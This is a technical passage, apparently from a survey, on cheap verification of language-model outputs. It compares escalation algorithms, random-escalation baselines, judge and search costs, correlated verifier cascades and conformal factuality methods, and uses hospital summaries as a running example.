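After 2,000 outputs, the guarantee is useless because its upper limit on the error rate is at least 100%. After 20,000, a user with a 5% target knows only that the false acceptance rate is probably below 40%. At the rate of doubtful summaries in the Groningen study, a user would need about 68,000 summaries to collect 10,000 doubtful ones.

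Actual error rates can be much closer to the target than the guaranteed bound is. With both targets at 5%, SSV's final error rates on the three MATH levels were between 4.3% and 5.3%. But Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different levels and targets, and a new user would have to choose these before knowing how well they work.

Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the average over all outputs. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong summaries have a wrong appointment date and 20 have a wrong dose. If the algorithm accepts one of the 80 and four of the 20, it meets a 5% target but misses a fifth of the wrong doses. A hospital could run SSV separately on summaries that mention high-risk medicines, but each run would include fewer errors and have a larger slack.

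### How much work it saves

Kiyani and colleagues also tested SSV on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit could make the puzzle unsolvable. DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that each digit was right, and the strong verifier was a program that compared the digit with the solution.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected result of choosing at random, for each puzzle, whether the strong verifier checks every digit or none. It is calculated from the other figures, with the probability set so that the average number of strong checks is the same.

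| Method | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Solved with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier only | 5.32 | 44.2% | – |
| SSV, targets of 1% | 2.87 | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| SSV, targets of 5% | 2.06 | 42.1% | 37.7% |
| SSV, targets of 10% | 1.24 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| SSV, targets of 30% | 0.68 | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Cheap check only | 0 | 33.6% | – |

With targets of 1%, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks than the strong verifier alone and solved almost as many puzzles. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of checks to 3.31 without solving any more. With targets of 30%, SSV did no better than the coin.

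On the hardest MATH problems, the generator tried again after each rejection until a solution passed or it ran out of attempts. SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, 29% fewer than the 2.8 the strong verifier alone used to reach 63.5%. Kiyani and colleagues report that accuracy on these problems rose almost in proportion to the number of strong checks, as it would if a coin toss decided which solutions to escalate. The cheap check is much less sharp on these problems, so its scores are little help in making that choice.

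The strong verifier for MATH was GPT-4o with the correct answer in its prompt. A real user doesn't have that answer, so the strong verifier would make more mistakes.

### Comparing the choice with chance

Do Rosario and Atef tested random escalation. They had Jev, the inexpensive decision model, check each of their 495 claims against its source. They kept Jev's verdict when its probability was close to 0 or 1 and sent the other claims, about a third of the total, to GPT-6 Astra.

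Using Astra for every claim reached a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, and the combination reached 74.1% at a third of the cost. Sending Astra a similar share of claims, chosen at random, worked just as well.

One reason is that Jev's probabilities separated supported claims from unsupported ones better than they identified Jev's own mistakes. Escalation depends on identifying those mistakes. If a check's confidence is as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones, it doesn't help decide which verdicts to review.

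Another reason is that Astra was hardly more accurate than Jev on this measure. Jev alone scored 73.3% and Astra alone 73.8%, so sending any share of claims to Astra at random should give a score between the two. A better choice of claims could have beaten both models, because they made different mistakes. Jev was right on 41 claims that Astra got wrong, and Astra was right on 34 that Jev got wrong. Astra's advantage was that it accepted fewer unsupported claims, 14.1% compared with Jev's 23.2%. The combination accepted 19.2%, and escalating a random third of claims should give about 20%. A hospital that cares most about catching wrong doses would therefore get less than half of the reduction it could get by sending every claim to Astra.

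Do Rosario and Atef also measured how much a user can overestimate the benefit by choosing a threshold and testing it on the same claims. That procedure gave an accuracy of 75.8%, 1.7 points higher than when they chose the threshold on some claims and tested it on others. The difference is larger than the combination's 0.8-point gain over Jev alone.

Before paying for a scheme that chooses which outputs to escalate, a customer can run the same test on a few hundred graded outputs. If random escalation does as well as the scheme, the customer needs a better cheap check or a stronger verifier, and changing the thresholds won't help.

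### Learning which cheap check to use

A customer may have several cheap checks, and the best one may depend on the question. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) extend SSV to this case in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*. They call the strong verifier the oracle. Their algorithm, Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), works as follows.

1. Pick one cheap check at random, favouring those that have done well so far.
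2. Combine its score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agree with this one. A small statistical formula, refitted as the oracle's verdicts come in, weighs the two.
3. Compare the combined score with that check's own two thresholds, then accept the answer, reject it or ask the oracle.
4. Audit some of the accepted and rejected answers.
5. After each verdict from the oracle, adjust the thresholds of the check that was used, and update the odds of picking each check.

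A check's odds of being picked depend on a penalty that combines its accuracy and price. Suppose the user gives the two equal weight and the answer is wrong. A check that costs 0.10 and gives the answer a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.46. A check that costs 0.20 and gives a score of 0.3 gets 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The more expensive check has the lower penalty, so it becomes more likely to be picked.

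OMVV uses audits only for learning. If an audit reveals that an accepted answer is wrong, the algorithm still accepts it, whereas SSV would reject it. A customer using OMVV would want to change it to reject such answers.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, on average, OMVV's total penalty exceeds that of the best single check by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of answers. When the number of answers quadruples, this limit doubles, so the limit per answer halves.

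They tested OMVV on answers from GPT-4o-mini, five per question. The two cheap checks were small open models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, priced at 0.10 and 0.20 times the price of an oracle call. For comparison, they ran SSV with each check on its own. All the methods had a target of 20% for both error rates. Cost is the average per answer, as a fraction of the price of one oracle call.

| Dataset | False acceptance: smaller check | False acceptance: larger check | False acceptance: OMVV | Cost: smaller check | Cost: larger check | Cost: OMVV |
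|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77% | 58% | 16% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 40% | 33% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Both single checks missed the false acceptance target on every dataset, while OMVV always met it. OMVV also solved more problems, with 73% accuracy on MATH compared with 68% and 70% for the single checks. Part of the difference in false acceptance comes from OMVV being stricter, since it rejected 19% of correct MATH answers while the single checks rejected about 8%.

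OMVV's advantage may come from using the agreement between the generator's answers, which the plain scores don't include, rather than from choosing between the checks. On MATH, the two small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so their scores alone were nearly useless. Hajihashemi and Shen credit the combined effect of both features, but they don't report testing a single check with the agreement score added. A customer could try that simpler combination first.

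The cost figure for MATH is also doubtful. Hajihashemi and Shen report that OMVV picked the smaller check with probability 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates, the cheap checks would cost at least 0.145 per answer. OMVV also called the oracle for 19.5% of answers, which brings the total to at least 0.34, rather than the reported 0.31. This total is about the same as the cost of using the larger check alone.

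### Guarantees on short streams

SSV's proof doesn't rule out a false acceptance rate of 77% on a stream this short, even though the target is 20%. The MATH test had 400 problems and at most 2,000 answers. With 300 wrong answers, a step size of 0.05 and an audit rate of 10%, the proof would allow the false acceptance rate to exceed the target by up to 72 percentage points, reaching 92%. Hajihashemi and Shen don't report their step sizes or audit rates, so the exact limit is unknown.

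OMVV's guarantee is weaker on the same stream, because each check has its own thresholds and receives only some of the wrong answers. If the 300 wrong answers were split equally between the two checks, the slack would be about 120 points and the proof would guarantee nothing. OMVV met its target in these tests, but the proof doesn't explain that result.

The single-check results also depend heavily on the order of the questions. In the main MATH test, the easy problems came before the hard ones, and SSV with the larger check accepted 58% of wrong answers. When the same problems alternated between easy and hard in blocks of 100, the rate was 20%, and with blocks of 25 it was 36%. OMVV stayed between 11% and 16% in all these tests, and this consistency is better evidence in its favour than any single comparison.

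Kiyani and colleagues got within one percentage point of their 5% and 20% targets on problems from the same benchmark, but their cheap check was a much stronger model. The large overshoots may come more from weak checks and poorly chosen settings than from any flaw in SSV. Either way, a customer with a few hundred outputs can't rely on the algorithm to find safe thresholds in time. A safer approach is to start with strict thresholds that escalate most outputs and relax them as graded examples accumulate.

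For MATH and TriviaQA, the oracle was GPT-4o, so the error rates on those two datasets measure disagreement with GPT-4o. For MATH, GPT-4o was given the correct answer to compare with, which is much easier than checking an answer from scratch. For the logic puzzles and the algebra, a program compared each answer with the known solution.

### Escalating claims within a document

In a long document, a cheap check can settle the easy claims and leave the others to a stronger one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses this approach to check reports by research agents against the web pages they retrieved:

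1. Cut the pages into passages of 15 sentences.
2. Find up to five passages that are most relevant to the claim.
3. Have a small entailment model compare the claim with each passage. If it gives a probability above 0.99 that a passage supports the claim, mark the claim as supported.
4. Send every other claim to a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for the final verdict.

The method has no lower threshold, so it never marks a claim as unsupported on a low score alone. This is sensible, because entailment models also give low scores to many true claims. But nearly all unsupported claims then go to the large model, so the method saves least on documents that contain many of them.

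The table gives results on two sets of claims with known labels: FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and SciFact-Open, which draws on scientific abstracts.

| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Claims settled by the entailment model | 261 (40%) | 111 (40%) |
| Accuracy on the settled claims | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of the large model alone | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of the two together | 94.0% | 86.2% |

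The combination needed 40% fewer verdicts from the large model. It was also more accurate, but only by about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, which is too few to matter.

The same threshold of 0.99 gave very different error rates on the two datasets. On SciFact-Open, about 11 of the 111 settled claims were wrong. All were false acceptances, since the entailment model can only settle a claim as supported. By the cost rule, skipping the large model makes sense on FEVER if a wrongly accepted claim costs less than about 65 calls to that model. On SciFact-Open, the limit is 10 calls, and most users would probably pay more than that to avoid accepting a false claim.

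However, the cost rule assumes that the strong verifier is always right. On SciFact-Open, the combination and the large model alone had almost the same accuracy. They can differ only on the 111 claims that the entailment model settled, so the large model must have made about as many mistakes on those claims as the entailment model did. Escalating them would have cost more and left about as many errors. To catch these errors, a user would need a better verifier, such as a scientist in the field.

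Lowering the threshold would save more calls but let in many more errors. When its score was between 0.95 and 0.99, the entailment model was correct on 86% of FEVER claims and 71% of SciFact-Open claims, so customers should test the threshold on documents like their own.

The large model's instructions tell it to choose "supported" when it is unsure, which avoids exaggerating the number of errors in a benchmark. A hospital should also change these instructions so that doubtful claims go to a physician.

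When the strong verifier is a person, escalating fewer claims may not reduce the number of documents that person has to open. Suppose a physician checks summaries of patients' notes, each summary has 20 claims, and the cheap check escalates each claim with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The physician would check an average of four claims per summary instead of 20, but almost 99% of summaries would have at least one escalated claim, so the physician would still have to open nearly every patient's notes.

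### Choosing a check before running one

All of these methods run a cheap check first and use its score to decide what to do next. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a router that chooses a check from the question and answer alone. A classifier predicts the risk of an error from features such as the answer's length, the question's complexity, and whether the answer contains numbers or citations, and the router uses that risk to choose the check. Cherif trained the classifier on benchmark results, so the method isn't training-free.

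The test used 150 questions and four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best single check had each model rate its own answers and reached an AUROC of 68.8%. An entailment check, which needed no further calls to the language model, reached 58.4%. The router sent 40% of the answers to the entailment check, which cut computation by a factor of about 1.7. Cherif estimates the router's AUROC at 63.4%, 5.4 points below that of self-rating.

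Sending a random 40% of outputs to the entailment check would save the same amount. The weighted average of the two checks' AUROCs is 64.6%, slightly above the router's estimate. That average only approximates the AUROC of random routing, but these figures are no evidence that the router works better than random selection.

The benchmark's results also changed a lot between versions. In an earlier version, with 24 questions and larger models, the entailment check ranked first with an average AUROC of 88%, and routing was reported to halve the cost for a loss of 3 points. The entailment check ranks third in the revised version. Three of the six checks also gave higher error scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a router that used them without first testing them on labelled answers would have accepted the wrong outputs.

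## What the checks cost for the same document

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang and colleagues report that the average article costs 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check in full. The table below adds the costs of other checks for the same article, assuming it has 15 claims and takes up 1,000 tokens with its instructions. The judge reads the article once, at the same prices as the full check, which are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

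| Check | Calculation | Cents per article | Share of full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker, if a source is available | 15 claims | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence, in the same reply | 50 extra tokens written | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| One reading by a judge | 1,000 tokens read, 300 written | 0.75 | 4% |
| One reading, then a full check of 20% of articles | 0.75 + 0.20 × 17.86 | 4.32 | 24% |
| The same, plus random audits of 10% of the rest | 0.75 + 0.28 × 17.86 | 5.75 | 32% |
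| Five fresh drafts, not yet compared | 5 × 1.45 | 7.25 | 41% |
| Five fresh drafts, compared by a small checker | 7.25 + 75 comparisons | 7.39 | 41% |
| Five fresh drafts, compared by the judge | 7.25 + 6,000 tokens read, 1,000 written | 10.55 | 59% |
| Full check | 6.40 for tokens + 11.46 for searches | 17.86 | 100% |

The figures for the small checker use MiniCheck's cost of $0.24 for about 13,000 claims. Stated confidence is nearly free only when the model gives it in the same reply as the article. A separate request has to include the article again, which raises the cost to about 0.38 cents.

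Some methods that look cheap cost more than the full check. Interrogative UQ, which involves questioning the generator about each claim, used roughly 254,000 tokens per topic. Even at $3 per million tokens, that would cost 76 cents.

### The price of the generator

Five fresh drafts cost five times as much as the original, so the price of this check depends on which model wrote the article.

| Generator | Five drafts, in cents | Full check, in cents | Drafts as a share of full check |
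|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.70 | 15.48 | 140% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.90 | 17.89 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.35 | 16.76 | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 21.60 | 3% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, redrafting costs more than searching for evidence on the claims. Google charges $12 per million output tokens for this model, including thinking tokens. At that price, 4.34 cents would buy about 3,600 tokens, several times the length of a short article, so most of the money probably went on thinking, which the customer pays for again with each draft.

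A customer with an expensive generator could have a cheaper model write the comparison drafts. The check would then also pick up the cheaper model's own mistakes and might raise more false alarms.

### Break-even conditions

Let F be the cost of a full check, g the cost of one draft and c the cost of comparing it with the original. Then k fresh drafts cost less than the full check if

k < F / (g + c)

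When comparing drafts costs almost nothing, the limit on drafts is the cost of checking divided by the cost of writing. That limit is 12 drafts for the average article, but only three with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge compares the drafts, at 0.66 cents per draft, the limit for the average article falls to eight.

For escalation, let C be the cost of the cheap check and e the share of outputs that go on to the full check. The combination costs C + eF, which is less than F if

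e < 1 − C/F

One reading by a judge meets this condition if the user escalates fewer than 96% of articles. For five drafts compared by the judge, the limit is 41%. Five drafts from Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the condition at any escalation rate.

This condition is too easy to meet, because a judge that picked articles at random would also meet it. Without the judge, a user could spend the same 4.32 cents per article on full checks of a random 24% of articles. The judge's reading is therefore worth paying for only if the 20% of articles it escalates contain more than 24% of the wrong ones. In general, if the judge escalates a share e of the outputs, that share has to contain more than e + C/F of the wrong ones. If the judge compares five drafts, the 20% it escalates would have to contain more than 79% of the wrong articles.

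A similar calculation shows when to replace one cheap check with a more expensive one. Suppose both catch equally many errors. The second saves money only if

C₂ − C₁ < (e₁ − e₂) × F

Replacing one reading with a comparison of five drafts adds 9.8 cents, so it would have to reduce the share of articles escalated by 55 percentage points to break even. That is impossible if the reading escalates only 20% of articles.

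Savings are also smaller when part of the token-heavy process still has to run. *LatentSift* (2026) describes a filter that cuts the number of software patches sent to a verifier model from 16 per task to about four. With one set of patches, the verifier's token use fell by 79%, from 366,200 to 76,000 per task. But almost every task also needed newly written tests, which took 244,300 tokens each time, so total token use fell by only 49%, from about 600,000 to 305,000 per task.

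### What current prices change

Prices have fallen since the *VEX-Bench* estimates. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a web search at 1 cent. If it wrote and checked the same articles as the older Sonnet models, with the same number of tokens and searches, a draft would cost 0.92 cents instead of 1.38, and a full check 8.86 cents instead of 17.89. Five drafts would then cost 52% as much as a full check, up from 39%, because the price of searching fell further than the price of tokens.

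The search price depends heavily on volume. Huang and colleagues assumed 2.5 cents per search, the rate on the smallest paid plan in SerpApi's *Plans and Pricing*. On the plan for a million searches a month, the rate is 0.375 cents, which would reduce the search cost of an average article from 11.46 cents to 1.7. Google charges 1.4 cents per query after 5,000 free ones a month, and a single request to its model can trigger several queries. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same 1-cent fee as Anthropic. Both companies also charge for the text a search returns, billed as tokens.

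The price of one reading varies even more. The next table uses the same 1,000 tokens read and 300 written, and adds 1,690 tokens of reasoning. *STRIVE* (2026) reports that average increase when six models reasoned in a scratchpad before completing a language task, which multiplied their output by 3.74.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cents without reasoning | Cents with reasoning |
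|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.50 | 2.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.00 | 4.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.00 | 8.76 |

The prices of Luna and Terra come from a slightly earlier version of OpenAI's published price list. One reading with reasoning by one of the most expensive models costs about as much as a full check with Sonnet 5.5, but includes no searches. Luna could read the article about 80 times for the same money.

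### Tokens for judging and for writing

Judging an answer used to take fewer tokens than writing one. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o solved 181 fairly easy mathematics problems and judged solutions by the much smaller Qwen3-4B. It used about 483 tokens per problem to solve and 193 to judge. GPT-4o's own solutions were right 95.2% of the time, and Qwen3-4B's were right 93.8% of the time. Of the Qwen3-4B solutions that GPT-4o accepted, 95.4% were right.

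The real saving was smaller than these counts suggest. The 193 tokens can't include the solution GPT-4o had to read, because that alone averaged 551 tokens. Rejected solutions also have to be replaced, and the 95.4% covers only the solutions GPT-4o kept.

The length of a reasoning model's verdict is a poor guide to its cost. *SLMJury* (2026) limits small judges to either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or 8,192 tokens with reasoning. Models that always reason use up the smaller limit before they reach a verdict. At Sonnet 5.5's price, 10 output tokens cost 0.01 cents and 8,192 cost 8.2 cents.

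A model that reasons longer isn't necessarily more accurate, either. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), which tests models on formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 196,900 reasoning tokens per attempt and scored below Grok 4.5, which used 6,600. Formal proofs are much harder than judging a news article, so these totals don't indicate what a verdict on an article would cost. But because token use can vary this much between models, a customer can't estimate the bill from the price per token alone.

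*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with reasoning turned on and off. When both modes reach the same outcome, the extra reasoning tokens don't improve accuracy. Where they differ, choosing the better mode can improve accuracy, but by less for larger models. A customer could run both modes on a few hundred graded outputs and pay for reasoning only if it corrects enough verdicts.

### Same price, different accuracy

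A reading costs the same whether or not the judge can recognise the errors. In the mathematics tests by Zhou and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions by weaker models more often contained contradictions or arithmetic mistakes, while those by stronger models tended to be consistent throughout. A customer who upgrades the generator may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors with each reading.

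Checks that use the same repeated answers can also differ in accuracy. Li and colleagues timed the *OpenHalDet* detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on a single data-centre GPU, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The table gives the average time for 100 examples.

| Detector | Extra output per example | Seconds per 100 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (grey-box) | None | 4.5 | 77.3% |
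| Stated confidence | 1 reply, 3 tokens | 10.9 | 57.7% |
| Self-evaluation (grey-box) | 1 reply, 68 tokens | 173.9 | 74.8% |
| Word overlap between answers | 5 answers, 224 tokens | 435.3 | 76.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 5 answers, 224 tokens | 441.1 | 77.0% |
| Semantic entropy (grey-box) | 5 answers, 224 tokens | 443.8 | 64.4% |

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy took almost the same time, but their AUROCs differ by about 13 points. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the generator's words were according to the probabilities it assigned them, matched SelfCheckGPT's AUROC in about a hundredth of the time, but it needs token probabilities. Among the black-box checks, stated confidence was 40 times faster than SelfCheckGPT but not much better than guessing.

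SelfCheckGPT spent nearly all of its 441 seconds generating the five answers. Comparing them took about five seconds, so a faster entailment model would hardly reduce the total.

The timings are more reliable than the AUROCs, which come from a small sample. MIND, the best detector on this model in the full benchmark at 75%, scored only 63% here. SAR also needs five extra answers, so its time of 5.1 seconds is suspect, and it probably reused stored answers. All the timings come from one machine. A customer of a large API can shorten the wait by requesting all five answers at once, although the tokens cost the same.

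### Waiting times and request limits

Cheaper judges aren't always faster. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares four judges on the same nine test panels. Jev, the commercial decision model, cost $0.063 and took 29 seconds. GPT-6 Luna cost 29 times as much and took 859 seconds. A DeepSeek model cost about a fifth as much as a Gemini model but took 6,298 seconds, compared with 950 for Gemini.

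Escalation makes waiting times uneven. Suppose one reading takes five seconds, and 20% of articles then need a full check that takes another 100, roughly VeriScore's time for a typical reply. The user would get 80% of articles after five seconds and the rest after 105, so the average of 25 seconds would not match either wait.

Customers can pay more for faster results. Anthropic's fast mode, available on some models, costs twice as much per token and generates up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. SerpApi also charges double for searches that are 2.2 times faster on average.

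Request limits can matter more than speed. SerpApi's smallest paid plan guarantees 200 searches an hour and includes 1,000 a month. At 4.6 searches per article, that is enough for about 43 articles an hour and about 217 a month. Redrafting needs no searches, but it multiplies the requests to the generator, which Anthropic limits by the customer's usage tier.

### Discounts for waiting and for repeated text

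Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve token prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply. For some models, OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. A hospital that prepares summaries overnight could use these discounts.

Batching suits fresh drafts and single readings because the customer can submit all the requests together. An agent's next query often depends on the previous search result, so batching helps agents less. Anthropic also offers no batch mode for the agents it hosts. With Sonnet 5.5, batching would reduce the cost of five drafts from 4.6 cents to 2.3 cents, or from 52% to 26% of the cost of the full check.

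Caching lowers the cost when many requests contain the same long text, because the provider stores the processed text and charges less for reading it again. Suppose a hospital checks 20 claims against 10,000 tokens of patient notes, with a separate request to Sonnet 5.5 for each claim. Without caching, reading the notes 20 times costs 40 cents. With caching, the first request costs 2.5 cents and the other 19 cost 0.1 cents each, for a total of 4.4 cents. The hospital has to send the first request before the others, and the basic cache lasts only five minutes. Caching saves little on a short article, where most of the cost is for the text the model writes.

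Caching saves agents money because they resend their growing history with every step. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which an agent builds verifiers for other agents' work, used 97 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens on 58 tasks. Between 93% and 94% of the input came from the cache. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, each task would cost about $3.78 without caching and $0.86 with it. An estimate that multiplies all input tokens by the standard price can therefore be several times too high.

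### Expert time and missed errors

If the strong verifier is a person, token prices hardly matter. An expert who charges $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per article costs $10 per article. Five drafts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive redrafts in the comparison, cost as much as 13 seconds of the expert's time. With the agent as the strong verifier, replacing one reading with five compared drafts had to reduce escalation by 55 percentage points to pay for itself. With the expert, it has to reduce escalation by only one point. A customer who escalates to experts should choose the cheap check that sends them the fewest correct outputs while catching as many errors as the others, even if it costs several times as much.

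Checking every article in full can be cheaper once the cost of missed errors is included. At the *VEX-Bench* prices, one reading with 20% escalation saves $13.54 per hundred articles compared with the full check. If it also lets through two more wrong articles per hundred, the full check is cheaper when each missed error costs more than $6.77. Correcting a misspelt street name might cost less than that, but treating a patient who took the wrong dose of a blood thinner would cost far more.

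## When a passed check justifies relying on an output

How far a user can trust an output that passes a check depends on how accurate the check is and how often the generator is wrong. Suppose a check passes 80% of correct outputs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from a generator that gets 5% wrong and 1,000 from one that gets 30% wrong.

| | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
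|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 190 | 140 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 17% | 63% |
| Wrong outputs passed | 10 | 60 |
| Correct outputs passed | 760 | 560 |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of error after a pass = odds before × false acceptance rate / (1 − false rejection rate)

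For this check the multiplier is 0.2 / 0.8, so a pass divides the odds of an error by four. At a 5% error rate, the odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 76, which is an error rate of about 1.3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The hospital that would pay for 200 physician reviews to avoid one wrong dose can tolerate errors in at most 0.5% of the summaries it accepts, so it could not rely on a pass from this check. To meet that limit while still rejecting 20% of correct summaries, the check would have to lower its false acceptance rate from 20% to below 8%.

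In Cherif's benchmark, the models got 2.5% of commonsense answers and 93% of scientific answers wrong. Among the answers that passed the 80% check, 0.6% of the commonsense ones and 77% of the scientific ones would still be wrong. Flags, by contrast, are less reliable when errors are rare. Kim and colleagues found that the precision of citation checkers drops sharply at realistic error rates.

### From claims to whole documents

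Suppose a model gets 5% of claims wrong, a check accepts 20% of wrong claims, and someone deletes or corrects every claim the check flags. Each claim then has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of being wrong and getting through. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through in a 40-claim document would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If the model got 30% of claims wrong, it would be 92%. To keep that chance at 5% for the model with the 5% error rate, the check could accept only about 2.6% of wrong claims.

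Errors in a document are not independent, though, because one false claim leads to others that fit it, as in the biography that described Rory Byrne as an architect. With an undetected error in 1% of claims, the average document contains 0.4 such errors. They would affect 40% of documents if no document had more than one, but only 4% if they always came in groups of ten. A user who needs to know how many documents contain an error therefore has to grade whole documents.

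Assuming independence is more dangerous when a user runs several checks on one output. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works through a case where half the answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. Some errors are easier to miss than others, so the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers. The second accepts 51% of those that remain, because they tend to be harder to catch, and the fifth accepts 74%. Of the answers that pass all five checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent.

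Han's numbers come from a mathematical model, but the correlation used in it is plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight attempts at the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, offer a way to limit the chance that a document contains any error. Their method deletes doubtful claims, using a threshold set on labelled examples:

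1. Collect n outputs similar to those the model will produce in use. Split them into claims and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim. The best score in their tests was the claim's support among five fresh drafts, with the model's stated confidence used to break ties.
3. For each output, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A threshold at that level would remove every false claim from the output. If all its claims are true, record the lowest possible score.
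4. Choose the acceptable chance of an error, α. Sort the n recorded scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. In each new output, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and have the model join the rest into a text.

Suppose a user labels nine outputs, and the highest scores given to a false claim in each are 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.93. For α = 20%, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.71. A new output with claims scoring 0.95, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.40 would keep the first two.

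The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new output comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its own highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible positions among them. In eight of those ten, the threshold removes it. In general,

1 − α ≤ Pr(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The method needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled outputs, where α is the tolerated error rate. The hospital that tolerates errors in 0.5% of summaries would have to label at least 199. If it labelled exactly 199, the worst one alone would set the threshold.

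The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled and new outputs could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. The labels must also be correct, and the final rewriting step must not add or remove claims. The scores don't have to be good. If they are useless, the method meets the target by deleting nearly everything, since an empty output contains no false claims.

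Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they found many errors in crowd workers' labels. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of outputs without errors from about 25% to 80%. For questions people typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 points, as did removing a tenth of the claims for mathematics problems.

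Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of error-free outputs matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 outputs. Still, a customer sets the threshold once, on one sample, so the share of error-free outputs they get may fall below the target.

Deleting claims can also do harm. A discharge summary that loses a true line about apixaban still satisfies the guarantee but could mislead the next doctor. Because the method scores each claim separately, it can delete one step of a calculation and keep a later step that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem in reasoning.

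### Keeping more of the text

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, give an example of how much of an answer a strict target can remove. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. With a 90% target, the original method deleted nearly the whole answer. Their own method kept almost all of it, but the guaranteed chance that it contained no errors was only 63%.

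The target probability that an answer is free of errors can vary from question to question, so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. The user sees this probability with each answer, usually between 50% and 85%. The probabilities were well calibrated in tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, so the figures measure agreement with its labels. A physician may also have little use for an answer with a 63% chance of being error-free.

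In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to retain more claims while keeping the target fixed. Their method, MACI, combines three open models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It then sorts the claims from most to least likely and multiplies the probabilities down the list, keeping claims until the product falls below a threshold. Suppose four claims have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. The running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.86 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three.

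The table shows the share of claims each method kept in answers to medical questions. Noh and colleagues held the target of Cherian and colleagues' method fixed for this comparison.

| Target for error-free answers | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

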